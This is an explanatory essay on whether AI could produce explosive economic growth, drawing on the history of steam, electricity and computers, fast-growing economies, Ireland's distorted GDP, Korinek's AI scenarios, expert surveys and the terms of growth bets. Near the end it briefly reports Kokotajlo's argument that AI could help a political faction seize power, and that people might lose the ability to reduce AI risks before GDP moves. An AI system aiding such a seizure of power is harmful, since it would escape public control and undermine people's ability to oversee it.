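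Growth in the United States has also been unusually smooth. *The sources of British economic growth since the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2023) finds that productivity growth in Britain peaked in the third quarter of the nineteenth century and again in the third quarter of the twentieth. Even so, these swings were a few percentage points at most.

Growth forecasts depend heavily on which historical data people look at. Davidson describes a survey in which experts expected world output per person to grow by an average of 2.1 percent a year to 2100, and every expert thought growth above 5 percent unlikely. The experts saw data for 1900 to 2000 but nothing about the earlier acceleration in growth, and the survey did not mention advanced AI.

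### Steam, electricity and computers

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts used growth accounting to compare three general-purpose technologies. For each, he added the effect of giving workers more of the new equipment to the effect of producing that equipment, or the power it supplied, more efficiently. The figures for electricity come from *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2002), and the others come from *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2003).

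| Technology | Period | Percentage points added to yearly growth in labour productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engines and railways, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Electricity, US | 1899–1929 | 0.54 |
| Computers, software and telecoms equipment, US | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

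James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, but the technology added almost nothing to British growth for 60 years. Steam was expensive, and water wheels were good enough for many mills. In 1830 steam and water supplied equal amounts of power. A horsepower of steam cost a textile mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. Better boilers then allowed engineers to use high-pressure steam, and the cost fell to £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910. Crafts estimates that steam took about 80 years to have a major effect, and his paper *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004) puts the peak about 100 years after Watt's invention.

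Growth during the Industrial Revolution was much slower than the name suggests. British GDP grew by 1.7 percent a year from 1780 to 1831, and total factor productivity (TFP) by only 0.3 percent. Spinning and ironmaking changed dramatically, but they were small parts of the economy.

The first commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electricity didn't bring large productivity gains to American factories until the 1920s, about 40 years later. The economic historian Paul David attributed the delay to the time it took to redesign the factories. Owners at first replaced the central steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. Once every machine had its own motor, they could arrange the machines in the order of the work.

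Crafts attributes 0.24 of electricity's 0.54 points to this reorganisation. The figures for steam and computers leave out such effects, so a fairer comparison uses 0.30 points for electricity, slightly less than steam added at its peak.

Computers and related equipment were already adding 0.68 percentage points a year to growth, more than steam ever had, when the economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. A little under 0.2 points of the gap between computers and steam exists because statisticians adjust computer prices for quality but had no such adjustment for steam engines.

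The contribution rose by another 0.9 points in the late 1990s, and total productivity growth rose by the same amount. That was about 25 years after the first microprocessor and 45 years after the first commercial computers. The boom ended around 2004. Output per hour grew by 3.3 percent a year from 1996 to 2004 and by 1.5 percent a year afterwards. If it had grown at the slower rate during the boom, it would have been about 15 percent lower by the end. That was a large gain, but it did not permanently raise the growth rate.

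The delay before a new technology has its main effect has become shorter each time, if computers are dated from the microprocessor. A delay of 25 years for AI would put its main effect in the late 2030s, counting from the neural network breakthroughs of 2012, or in the late 2040s, counting from ChatGPT. The delay could be shorter still, because AI reaches users through computers and networks they already have. Prices also suggest a faster effect, since the cost of steam power fell by about 2 percent a year between 1830 and 1910, and even cautious estimates show the price of AI falling much faster.

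The size of the effect is harder to reconcile with the boldest forecasts. If AI added as much as steam, electricity and computers combined, each at the highest rate in the table, it would raise growth by 2.7 percentage points, from 2 percent to 4.7 percent. That is within the 4 to 5 percent that Moll and Imas consider a reasonable baseline. Growth of 10 percent would require AI to add about 8 points, more than four times what computers added at their peak.

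### Railways and the imagined alternative

These figures do not show how much slower growth would have been without each technology. That depends on what people would have done instead, as the economic historian Robert Fogel showed for American railways.

Suppose a railway carries 100 tons of wheat at $1 a ton, and a canal boat would have charged $3. Fogel called the difference in cost the social saving:

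(price by water − price by rail) × amount sent by rail = ($3 − $1) × 100 = $200

If the only alternative were a wagon at $20 a ton, the saving would be $1,900. If people would have built better canals without railways, lowering the price to $2 a ton, the saving would be only $100. In every case the formula gives an upper limit on the saving, because farmers would have sent less wheat at the higher price.

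In 1964, Fogel concluded that railways saved the United States less than 5 percent of its 1890 output, after allowing for canals and roads that Americans could have built instead. Many historians had thought American growth impossible without railways. Gary Hawke made a similar calculation for England and Wales in 1850 and put the saving at £9.7 million, or 1.9 percent of British GDP. Without Watt's steam engine, British income in 1800 would have been about 0.1 percent lower, because older engines and water wheels could have done most of its work.

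The treatment of investment makes just as much difference. Crafts (2002) finds that railways added 0.20 points a year to British labour productivity growth from 1830 to 1860, but 0.15 of those points come from the money spent on track and trains. The social saving leaves out this part because investors could have earned a similar return elsewhere, which reduces the estimate to 0.05 points. Growth accounting gives the full 0.20 because it treats the money as if it would otherwise not have been invested. Crafts thinks many economists would choose something in between.

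Estimates for AI have the same problem. A law firm without AI document review might use older software or hire more junior staff, and the gain from AI is much smaller if the alternative is older software.

### Countries that grew by 10 percent a year

Several countries have grown at the rates Amodei predicts. The figures below are rounded and come from national accounts or, for Japan, from the economic historian Angus Maddison.

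| Country | Period | Real GDP growth per year | Main source of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1950–1973 | about 9% | Catching up |
| South Korea | 1963–1996 | 9–10% | Catching up |
| China | 1978–2010 | about 10% | Catching up |
| United States | 1939–1944 | about 14% | War production |
| Guyana | 2019–2024 | about 40% | Oil |

Japan, South Korea and China began far behind the richest countries. They could buy machines that already worked, copy methods that others had spent decades developing and move farmers into factories, where they produced much more. All three also saved and invested a large share of their output.

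Growth of this kind ends when there is little left to copy, because the richest country's next technology does not exist yet. A country with a tenth of the income per person of the United States would catch up in about 40 years if its income per person grew by 8 percent a year and American income per person grew by 2 percent. Japan's growth fell to about 4 percent a year after 1973 and to around 1 percent after 1990.

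The Asian examples also support the case for fast growth, because they show that a very large country can build factories, power stations and cities fast enough to grow by 10 percent a year for three decades, if it knows what to build. If AI produced new technology much faster than people do, rich countries could similarly have more good ideas than they had yet put to use. Growth of 30 percent would still be three times as fast as anything these Asian countries managed.

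US real GDP almost doubled in five years during the Second World War, as the government bought ships, aircraft and weapons in huge quantities. Unemployment fell from about 15 percent in 1940 to just over 1 percent in 1944, people worked longer hours, and many women took paid jobs for the first time. Real GDP then fell by about 12 percent in 1946, when the orders stopped. Demand on this scale can raise output very quickly, but only until everyone who can work is working, and the US economy has far fewer idle workers today than it did in 1940.

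Guyana has grown faster than the threshold for explosive growth. A group of companies led by ExxonMobil began pumping oil off its coast in December 2019, and real GDP was about five times as large by 2024. GDP grew by more than 60 percent in 2022, while the economy outside oil grew by roughly 12 percent. The country has fewer than a million people, so a few floating platforms built abroad could transform its GDP. Much of the oil income goes to the foreign companies, as repayment of their costs and as profit.

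A small country that attracted many AI data centres could have a boom like Guyana's oil boom, but we could infer little about growth in the world economy from either. Oil output also stops growing once all the planned wells are running, while growth at the frontier requires technology to keep improving.

### Ireland's 26 percent

In July 2016 Ireland's Central Statistics Office reported that real GDP had grown by 26 percent in 2015. Employment grew by less than 3 percent. The economist Paul Krugman called the GDP figure "leprechaun economics".

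Most of the jump came from multinational companies moving assets, especially patents and other intellectual property, to their Irish subsidiaries. Apple was probably responsible for much of it. Suppose an Irish subsidiary sells $100 of software abroad and pays a sister company in another country $90 for the right to use the code. The subsidiary adds $10 to Irish GDP. If the group transfers ownership of the code to the subsidiary, the subsidiary no longer pays the $90 and adds $100 to GDP, even though the programmers and customers are the same people in the same places.

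Ireland followed the international rules correctly, but GDP assigns the income from an asset to the country of its legal owner, and a patent can change countries without any staff or equipment moving. Irish statisticians have since published a measure called modified gross national income, which removes most of these effects. In 2016 it was about 30 percent lower than GDP.

AI companies could cause the same distortion, since an AI model is a file and a set of legal rights. If a developer moved rights that earn $60 billion a year to a country with a GDP of $600 billion, that country would appear to grow by 10 percent. The country that lost the rights would appear to shrink, and world output would not change. Anyone who sees a sudden AI boom in one country's GDP should therefore check whether employment, wages and electricity use also rose, and whether another country's exports fell at the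 same time.

### How strongly history counts against a break

Davidson argues from history that growth has risen tenfold before, from 0.3 to 3 percent, so another tenfold rise to 30 percent is possible. Benjamin Jones objects that the ratio depends on a very uncertain starting point. If ancient growth was 0.03 percent, the rise was a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300 percent growth plausible. It is much more certain that growth rose by about 3 percentage points. A second rise of that size would take it to about 6 percent.

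Davidson accepts that the ratio is fragile, but argues that Jones's rule would have misled an economist in 1600. Growth had risen by about 0.3 points by then, so the rule would have made 3 percent growth look impossible. This is a good answer to anyone who rules out 30 percent growth completely, but it relies on hindsight. An economist in 1950 who expected another tenfold rise would have been wrong for the next 75 years.

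Jones also notes that 25 years of 30 percent growth would make people about 700 times as rich, while the rise from bare survival to present American incomes was a factor of about 100. Airlines, hospitals and power grids would have to be replaced repeatedly, and their owners and workers would try to prevent it. Davidson replies that growth could continue for years without new kinds of products. When he wrote, world output per person was about $10,000 a year, and some people already spent more than $1 million a year. Giving everyone that standard of living would take about 18 years at 30 percent growth. But some of what rich people buy, such as land in central London, would stay scarce however much AI produced.

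Computers are the best evidence against a break in the growth trend. They were general-purpose, improved extraordinarily fast and helped with research, but growth did not speed up for long. Anyone who expects AI to have a larger effect on growth has to explain why it would differ from computers.

The usual explanation for 150 years of steady growth is that earlier machines replaced people only at particular tasks, so labour stayed scarce. The models of explosive growth also imply steady growth under those conditions, so we can't infer from this record what would happen if machines could do almost any job. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have taken over human work slowly so far, even with electricity and computers.

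Hanson counts two changes of era in two million years, and the estimated chance of another depends on whether we measure by years or by doublings of output. Measured by years, it is about one in 100,000 per decade. Output doubled only eight or nine times in each of the earlier eras and has doubled about seven times since 1765, so two changes in roughly 24 doublings gives a chance of about 8 percent per doubling. At present growth rates, that is between 3 and 4 percent per decade. Measuring by doublings seems more sensible, because inventions depend on how much people produce and learn rather than on the passage of time. But with only two cases, even that estimate is little more than a guess.

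The historical record gives a somewhat better idea of how suddenly growth might speed up. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looked for times when world output doubled without first having doubled over a period up to four times as long. It found only two, both before 3000 BC, when the data are very poor. The Industrial Revolution was not one of them, because growth built up gradually. If the pattern since then holds, the world economy should double over about ten years, growing roughly 7 percent a year, before it ever grows 30 percent in a single year.

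## Making a forecast that can be judged

The historical record gives some idea of how fast growth might speed up, but not when. A forecast that anyone can check needs a number, a date and a rule for deciding whether it came true. Most public predictions by AI leaders lack at least one of these.

### From assumptions to GDP in 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), written for the Anthropic Institute, calculates what different assumptions about AI would mean for the US economy in January 2030. Its three scenarios differ mainly in five inputs, shown in the first five rows of this table. The last two rows are results.

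| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers instead of helping them | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per 100 tasks automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| US GDP compared with a path without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
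| GDP growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

In the substantial scenario, people use AI for 40 percent of the work it can affect, which is 12 percent of all work. Labour receives 60 percent of income, and a productivity gain of 57 percent has a natural logarithm of 0.45, so

TFP gain ≈ 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 3.2%

GDP rises by more than that because automation also requires more capital. When AI takes over a task, the economy needs machines to do it, and the worker eventually does something else. Capital ends up 14 percent higher than it would have been without AI, which adds about 5 percent to GDP.

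In the extreme scenario, extra capital raises GDP even more than the gain in TFP does. TFP ends up 13 percent higher, while capital rises 56 percent above its no-AI path. The MIT Stone Center's figure of 2.10 points a year for this scenario covers only the TFP gain and averages it over six years, although most of the change comes after 2027. GDP growth therefore speeds up by much more than 2.10 points.

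So much new capital is hard to believe in. An extra 56 percent on the country's $70 trillion of capital is roughly $40 trillion. Most of it would have to arrive within three and a half years, at more than $11 trillion a year, while AI companies now invest about $1 trillion a year. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in what capital earns. They accept that this is more than five years of saving at historical rates would supply, but argue that companies can build computing capacity in a year or two and raise the money for it around the world. They also show what happens under other assumptions:

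| Growth in capital per 1% rise in its earnings | GDP, substantial | GDP, extreme | Average wage, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +6.4% | +21.3% | −9.2% |
| 3% (main version) | +8.3% | +32.4% | +9.7% |
| 6% | +9.1% | +37.2% | +18.3% |
| No limit | +10.0% | +43.3% | +30.1% |

If capital is hard to add, a third of the extra GDP in the extreme scenario disappears and the average worker earns less than without AI.

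The model omits some effects that would lower growth and some that would raise it. In the model, demand does not slump when displaced workers cut their spending. Robots do not improve rapidly, so AI affects only office, sales and professional jobs, which employ 62 percent of workers. Research hardly speeds up, because physical work holds it back. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030, which Korinek and colleagues call a likely lower bound. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an online version that lets readers enter their own assumptions, reports that several outside reviewers disagreed with parts of the model. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while more than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technology.

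Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their three scenarios, so these are not yet forecasts, and growth of 4 percent would not prove any of them wrong. Moll and Imas support their own view by noting that only the extreme scenario reaches double-digit growth, but that does not make the extreme scenario unlikely. The default result of Epoch AI's GATE model, growth of 30 percent a year by 2035, should also not be read as a forecast. Cunningham quotes the model's lead author, Ege Erdil, as saying that he does not personally expect the United States to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

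### What experts expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for probabilities in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with excellent records in forecasting contests, and 401 members of the public.

Economists estimated the probabilities of three scenarios for what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, at no more than the cost of human work today. The economists' average probabilities were 39 percent for the slow scenario, 47 percent for the moderate one and 14 percent for the rapid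 one.

The table shows median forecasts of yearly US GDP growth, first accounting for all uncertainty about AI and then assuming the rapid scenario happens. "AI experts" combines the company and policy groups.

| | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
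| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Most official and private growth forecasts for the late 2020s are close to 2 percent, so 2.5 percent already includes some benefit from AI. The economists' reasons for not forecasting higher growth included slow adoption, an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. They were much less certain about the rapid scenario, where their median estimates gave an 80 percent chance of growth between 1 and 7 percent in the late 2040s.

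The forecasts for 2025–2029 are a weak test of what rapid AI would do, because AI might not reach that level until the end of 2030. The forecasts for the late 2040s are more informative, but even they may follow past trends too closely, because the survey displayed historical data prominently. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts whom Karger and colleagues invited completed the survey, perhaps because it took about eight hours.

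People's expectations about AI may also imply faster growth than they forecast directly. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. They then used their model to calculate the growth those answers implied. Among the 3,259 people who answered every question, the median was 5.3 percent in the year to January 2030, more than twice the 2.4 percent that the public forecast directly in the other survey.

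More than half of that gap comes from the choice of period. In the median result of Anthropic's survey, GDP ends up 8.6 percent above its no-AI path, which implies average growth of only about 3.7 percent over 2025–2029. The choice matters even more in the extreme scenario, where growth is over 15 percent in the final year but averages about 8 percent over the five years.

### Whether experts disagree about AI or about economics

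*The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (Cunningham, 2025) called for more forecasts of AI's economic effects. Cunningham has separately collected 14 such forecasts, which range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year, and attributes this range to disagreement about AI rather than about economics.

The collection mostly supports this. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points and an IMF estimate of 0.2 points for Europe both assume that AI can help with about a fifth of tasks. Goldman Sachs's estimate of 1.5 points leaves out physical and outdoor jobs. The two highest figures, 18 points from Korinek and Donghyun Suh and 30 from GATE, come from models in which AI eventually automates nearly everything. But an economist who models limited AI does not necessarily believe that AI will stay limited.

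Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion by breaking down the variance, a measure of spread, in economists' forecasts for 2025–2029. About 84 percent of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty, 16 percent from disagreement about growth at a given level of AI, and only 0.3 percent from disagreement about how far AI will progress.

The 0.3 percent is probably too low. For this calculation, Karger and colleagues merged the slow and moderate scenarios, so an economist sure of slow progress and another sure of moderate progress count as agreeing about AI. Any resulting difference in their growth forecasts counts as a disagreement about economics. They also capped growth at 10 percent to limit the influence of outliers, which hides any disagreement between 10 and 30 percent.

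The result also depends on how much people expect rapid AI progress to raise growth. Suppose two economists both expect growth of 2 percent without rapid progress and 3.5 percent with it, but one gives rapid progress a 5 percent chance and the other 35 percent. Their probability-weighted forecasts differ by only 0.45 percentage points. If both expected 30 percent growth with rapid progress, the same probabilities would put their forecasts 8.4 points apart.

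Other evidence from the survey is more convincing. Economists who thought rapid progress more likely than their colleagues did forecast only slightly higher growth. A separate panel in February 2026 rated the rapid scenario more likely but made about the same economic forecasts. The median economist who assumed that AI could outdo people at most tasks still expected 3.5 percent growth. Some of them may have pictured weaker robots than the scenario described, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 3.5 and 30 percent.

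Cunningham therefore seems right about why published estimates vary so much. But most economists in the survey would not forecast explosive growth even if they expected rapid AI progress, so for them the disagreement is largely about economics.

### The terms of a bet

Disputes like this can go on indefinitely unless both sides agree in advance on what would settle them. Moll's bet is a good example of such an agreement. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sets out three wagers that all depend on the same outcome. The philosopher William MacAskill put $10,000 against $40,000 from Moll. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each put $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho.

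The terms specify BEA's quarterly series for real US GDP per person. MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen win if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, it is at least 15 percent above its highest level in any quarter up to a year earlier. Moll proposed the comparison with a previous peak, which prevents a win through recovery from a recession. If output per person fell from 100 to 85 and rose back to 98 within a year, it would have grown 15.3 percent but still be below its peak. Similarly, in the third quarter of 2020, US GDP grew at an annual rate of more than 30 percent as businesses reopened, yet remained below its pre-pandemic level.

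MacAskill added that only humans count as population. If statisticians counted millions of AI systems as people, output per person could fall while the economy boomed.

A forecast should also specify which estimate counts, because growth figures are revised. BEA's first estimate of growth in the third quarter of 2026 was 3.4 percent, as Wiseman reported, and its second was 4.3 percent, so a forecast of "more than 4 percent" would have been wrong at first and right after the revision. In Moll's bet, the fast-growth side wins as soon as any BEA release shows a qualifying quarter, unless the figure is between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, in which case both sides wait for BEA's third estimate. Later revisions do not reopen the bet.

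Even "growth in 2027" is ambiguous. Suppose GDP is 100 in every quarter of 2026, then 101, 102, 103 and 104 in 2027. Average output in 2027 is 2.5 percent higher than in 2026, but output in the last quarter is 4 percent higher than a year earlier. Musk's guess of about 4 percent for 2027 would be right only by the second measure.

MacAskill's side would win the bet in about 2030 under Anthropic's extreme scenario. The scenario's growth figure of 15.4 percent is a difference in logarithms, equal to 16.6 percent in ordinary terms. If the population grows by a third of a percent a year, as the model assumes for the labour force, output per person rises by about 16 percent.

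Moll would win the bet even if growth reached 12 percent, which is within Amodei's range and far above the 4 to 5 percent that Moll considers reasonable. The 4-to-1 odds also don't measure anyone's beliefs exactly, because the fast-growth side would collect its winnings in a much richer economy, where an extra $100,000 might matter less. The contract adjusts the stakes for inflation but not for rising incomes.

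*Explosive Growth Bet* describes an earlier wager between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders with a higher threshold and a later deadline. Barnett wins if either inflation-adjusted world output or world energy consumption exceeds 130 percent of its previous yearly peak in any year before 2043. The energy condition offers some protection against errors in GDP, although an economy could also grow quickly by using energy more efficiently. A bet on world output is harder to settle than one on US output because world output depends on how statisticians convert currencies.

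Forecasters who want to learn more from the outcome should give probabilities for several thresholds. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Suppose a sceptic and an optimist give these probabilities that yearly growth in output per person will exceed each threshold at least once by the end of 2033:

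| Threshold | Sceptic | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 60% |
| 10% | 3% | 35% |
| 15% | 1% | 20% |

If growth peaks at 7 percent, the sceptic does better if only the 15 percent threshold counts. Across all three thresholds, the optimist does better, with a score of 0.11 against 0.21, because the sceptic thought even 5 percent was unlikely. Adding earlier deadlines would help, because one country's growth over one period is very little evidence about who forecasts well.

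### Whether GDP would move in time

GDP could give poor warning of what AI is about to do, even though it is the natural measure for claims about economic growth. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that the most important date is when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and that this could come before growth speeds up. More capable AI would cause both, but they might require different abilities and take different amounts of time. A single system that costs $1 million a day to run might help a political faction take power, while automating ordinary jobs requires AI that is cheaper than workers, and often new factories that take years to build. Governments might also keep their best systems off the market.

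Kokotajlo's historical example is that European empires conquered much of the world before world output took off. One critic replied that Europe was already changing unusually fast. Britain's population grew by about 0.4 percent a year from 1500 to 1700, almost three times as fast as in the previous five centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that this weakened the example. The main argument does not depend on the example, since Kokotajlo claims only that nobody can count on GDP growth to speed up first.

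GDP might also become harder to interpret if the world changes radically. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the Karger survey, reports that some respondents doubted whether US GDP would still be relevant in such a world. For example, some were unsure whether it would include output in space.

The share of work that people do with AI should change earlier. Korinek and colleagues assume that the first two inputs in their model follow S-curves from the same starting point in mid-2026. Multiplying the two gives AI's share of all work:

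| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Mid-2027 | 1.9% | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| Mid-2028 | 2.6% | 5.3% | 12% |
| January 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

A good yearly survey could begin to distinguish the extreme scenario from the modest one in 2027. Its results would be misleading if people reported using AI for tasks they then had to redo, or did not know which of their software contained AI. The 1.4 percent figure is also uncertain, because it combines data on how people use Claude with a rough reading of business surveys.

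Employment and wages offer another check. In the extreme scenario, unemployment among office and professional workers reaches 17.9 percent by 2030, while wages in other occupations rise 34 percent above what they would be without AI. Monthly job figures would show a change of that size well before 2030. But a recession also raises unemployment, and a fall in immigration can raise builders' pay, so both changes together would be better evidence for the scenario than either alone.

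Figures for AI GDP and AI companies' revenue are available sooner than most evidence of wider benefits, but both can rise because businesses are experimenting with AI that does not yet help them much. Capability tests give the earliest sign of new abilities, though a model can pass a test long before companies trust it with that kind of work.

Long-term interest rates, after subtracting expected inflation, could rise before AI becomes much more capable. People who expect to be far richer have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. However, people who expect a catastrophe also have less reason to save, and heavy government borrowing can raise rates even if expectations about AI don't change.
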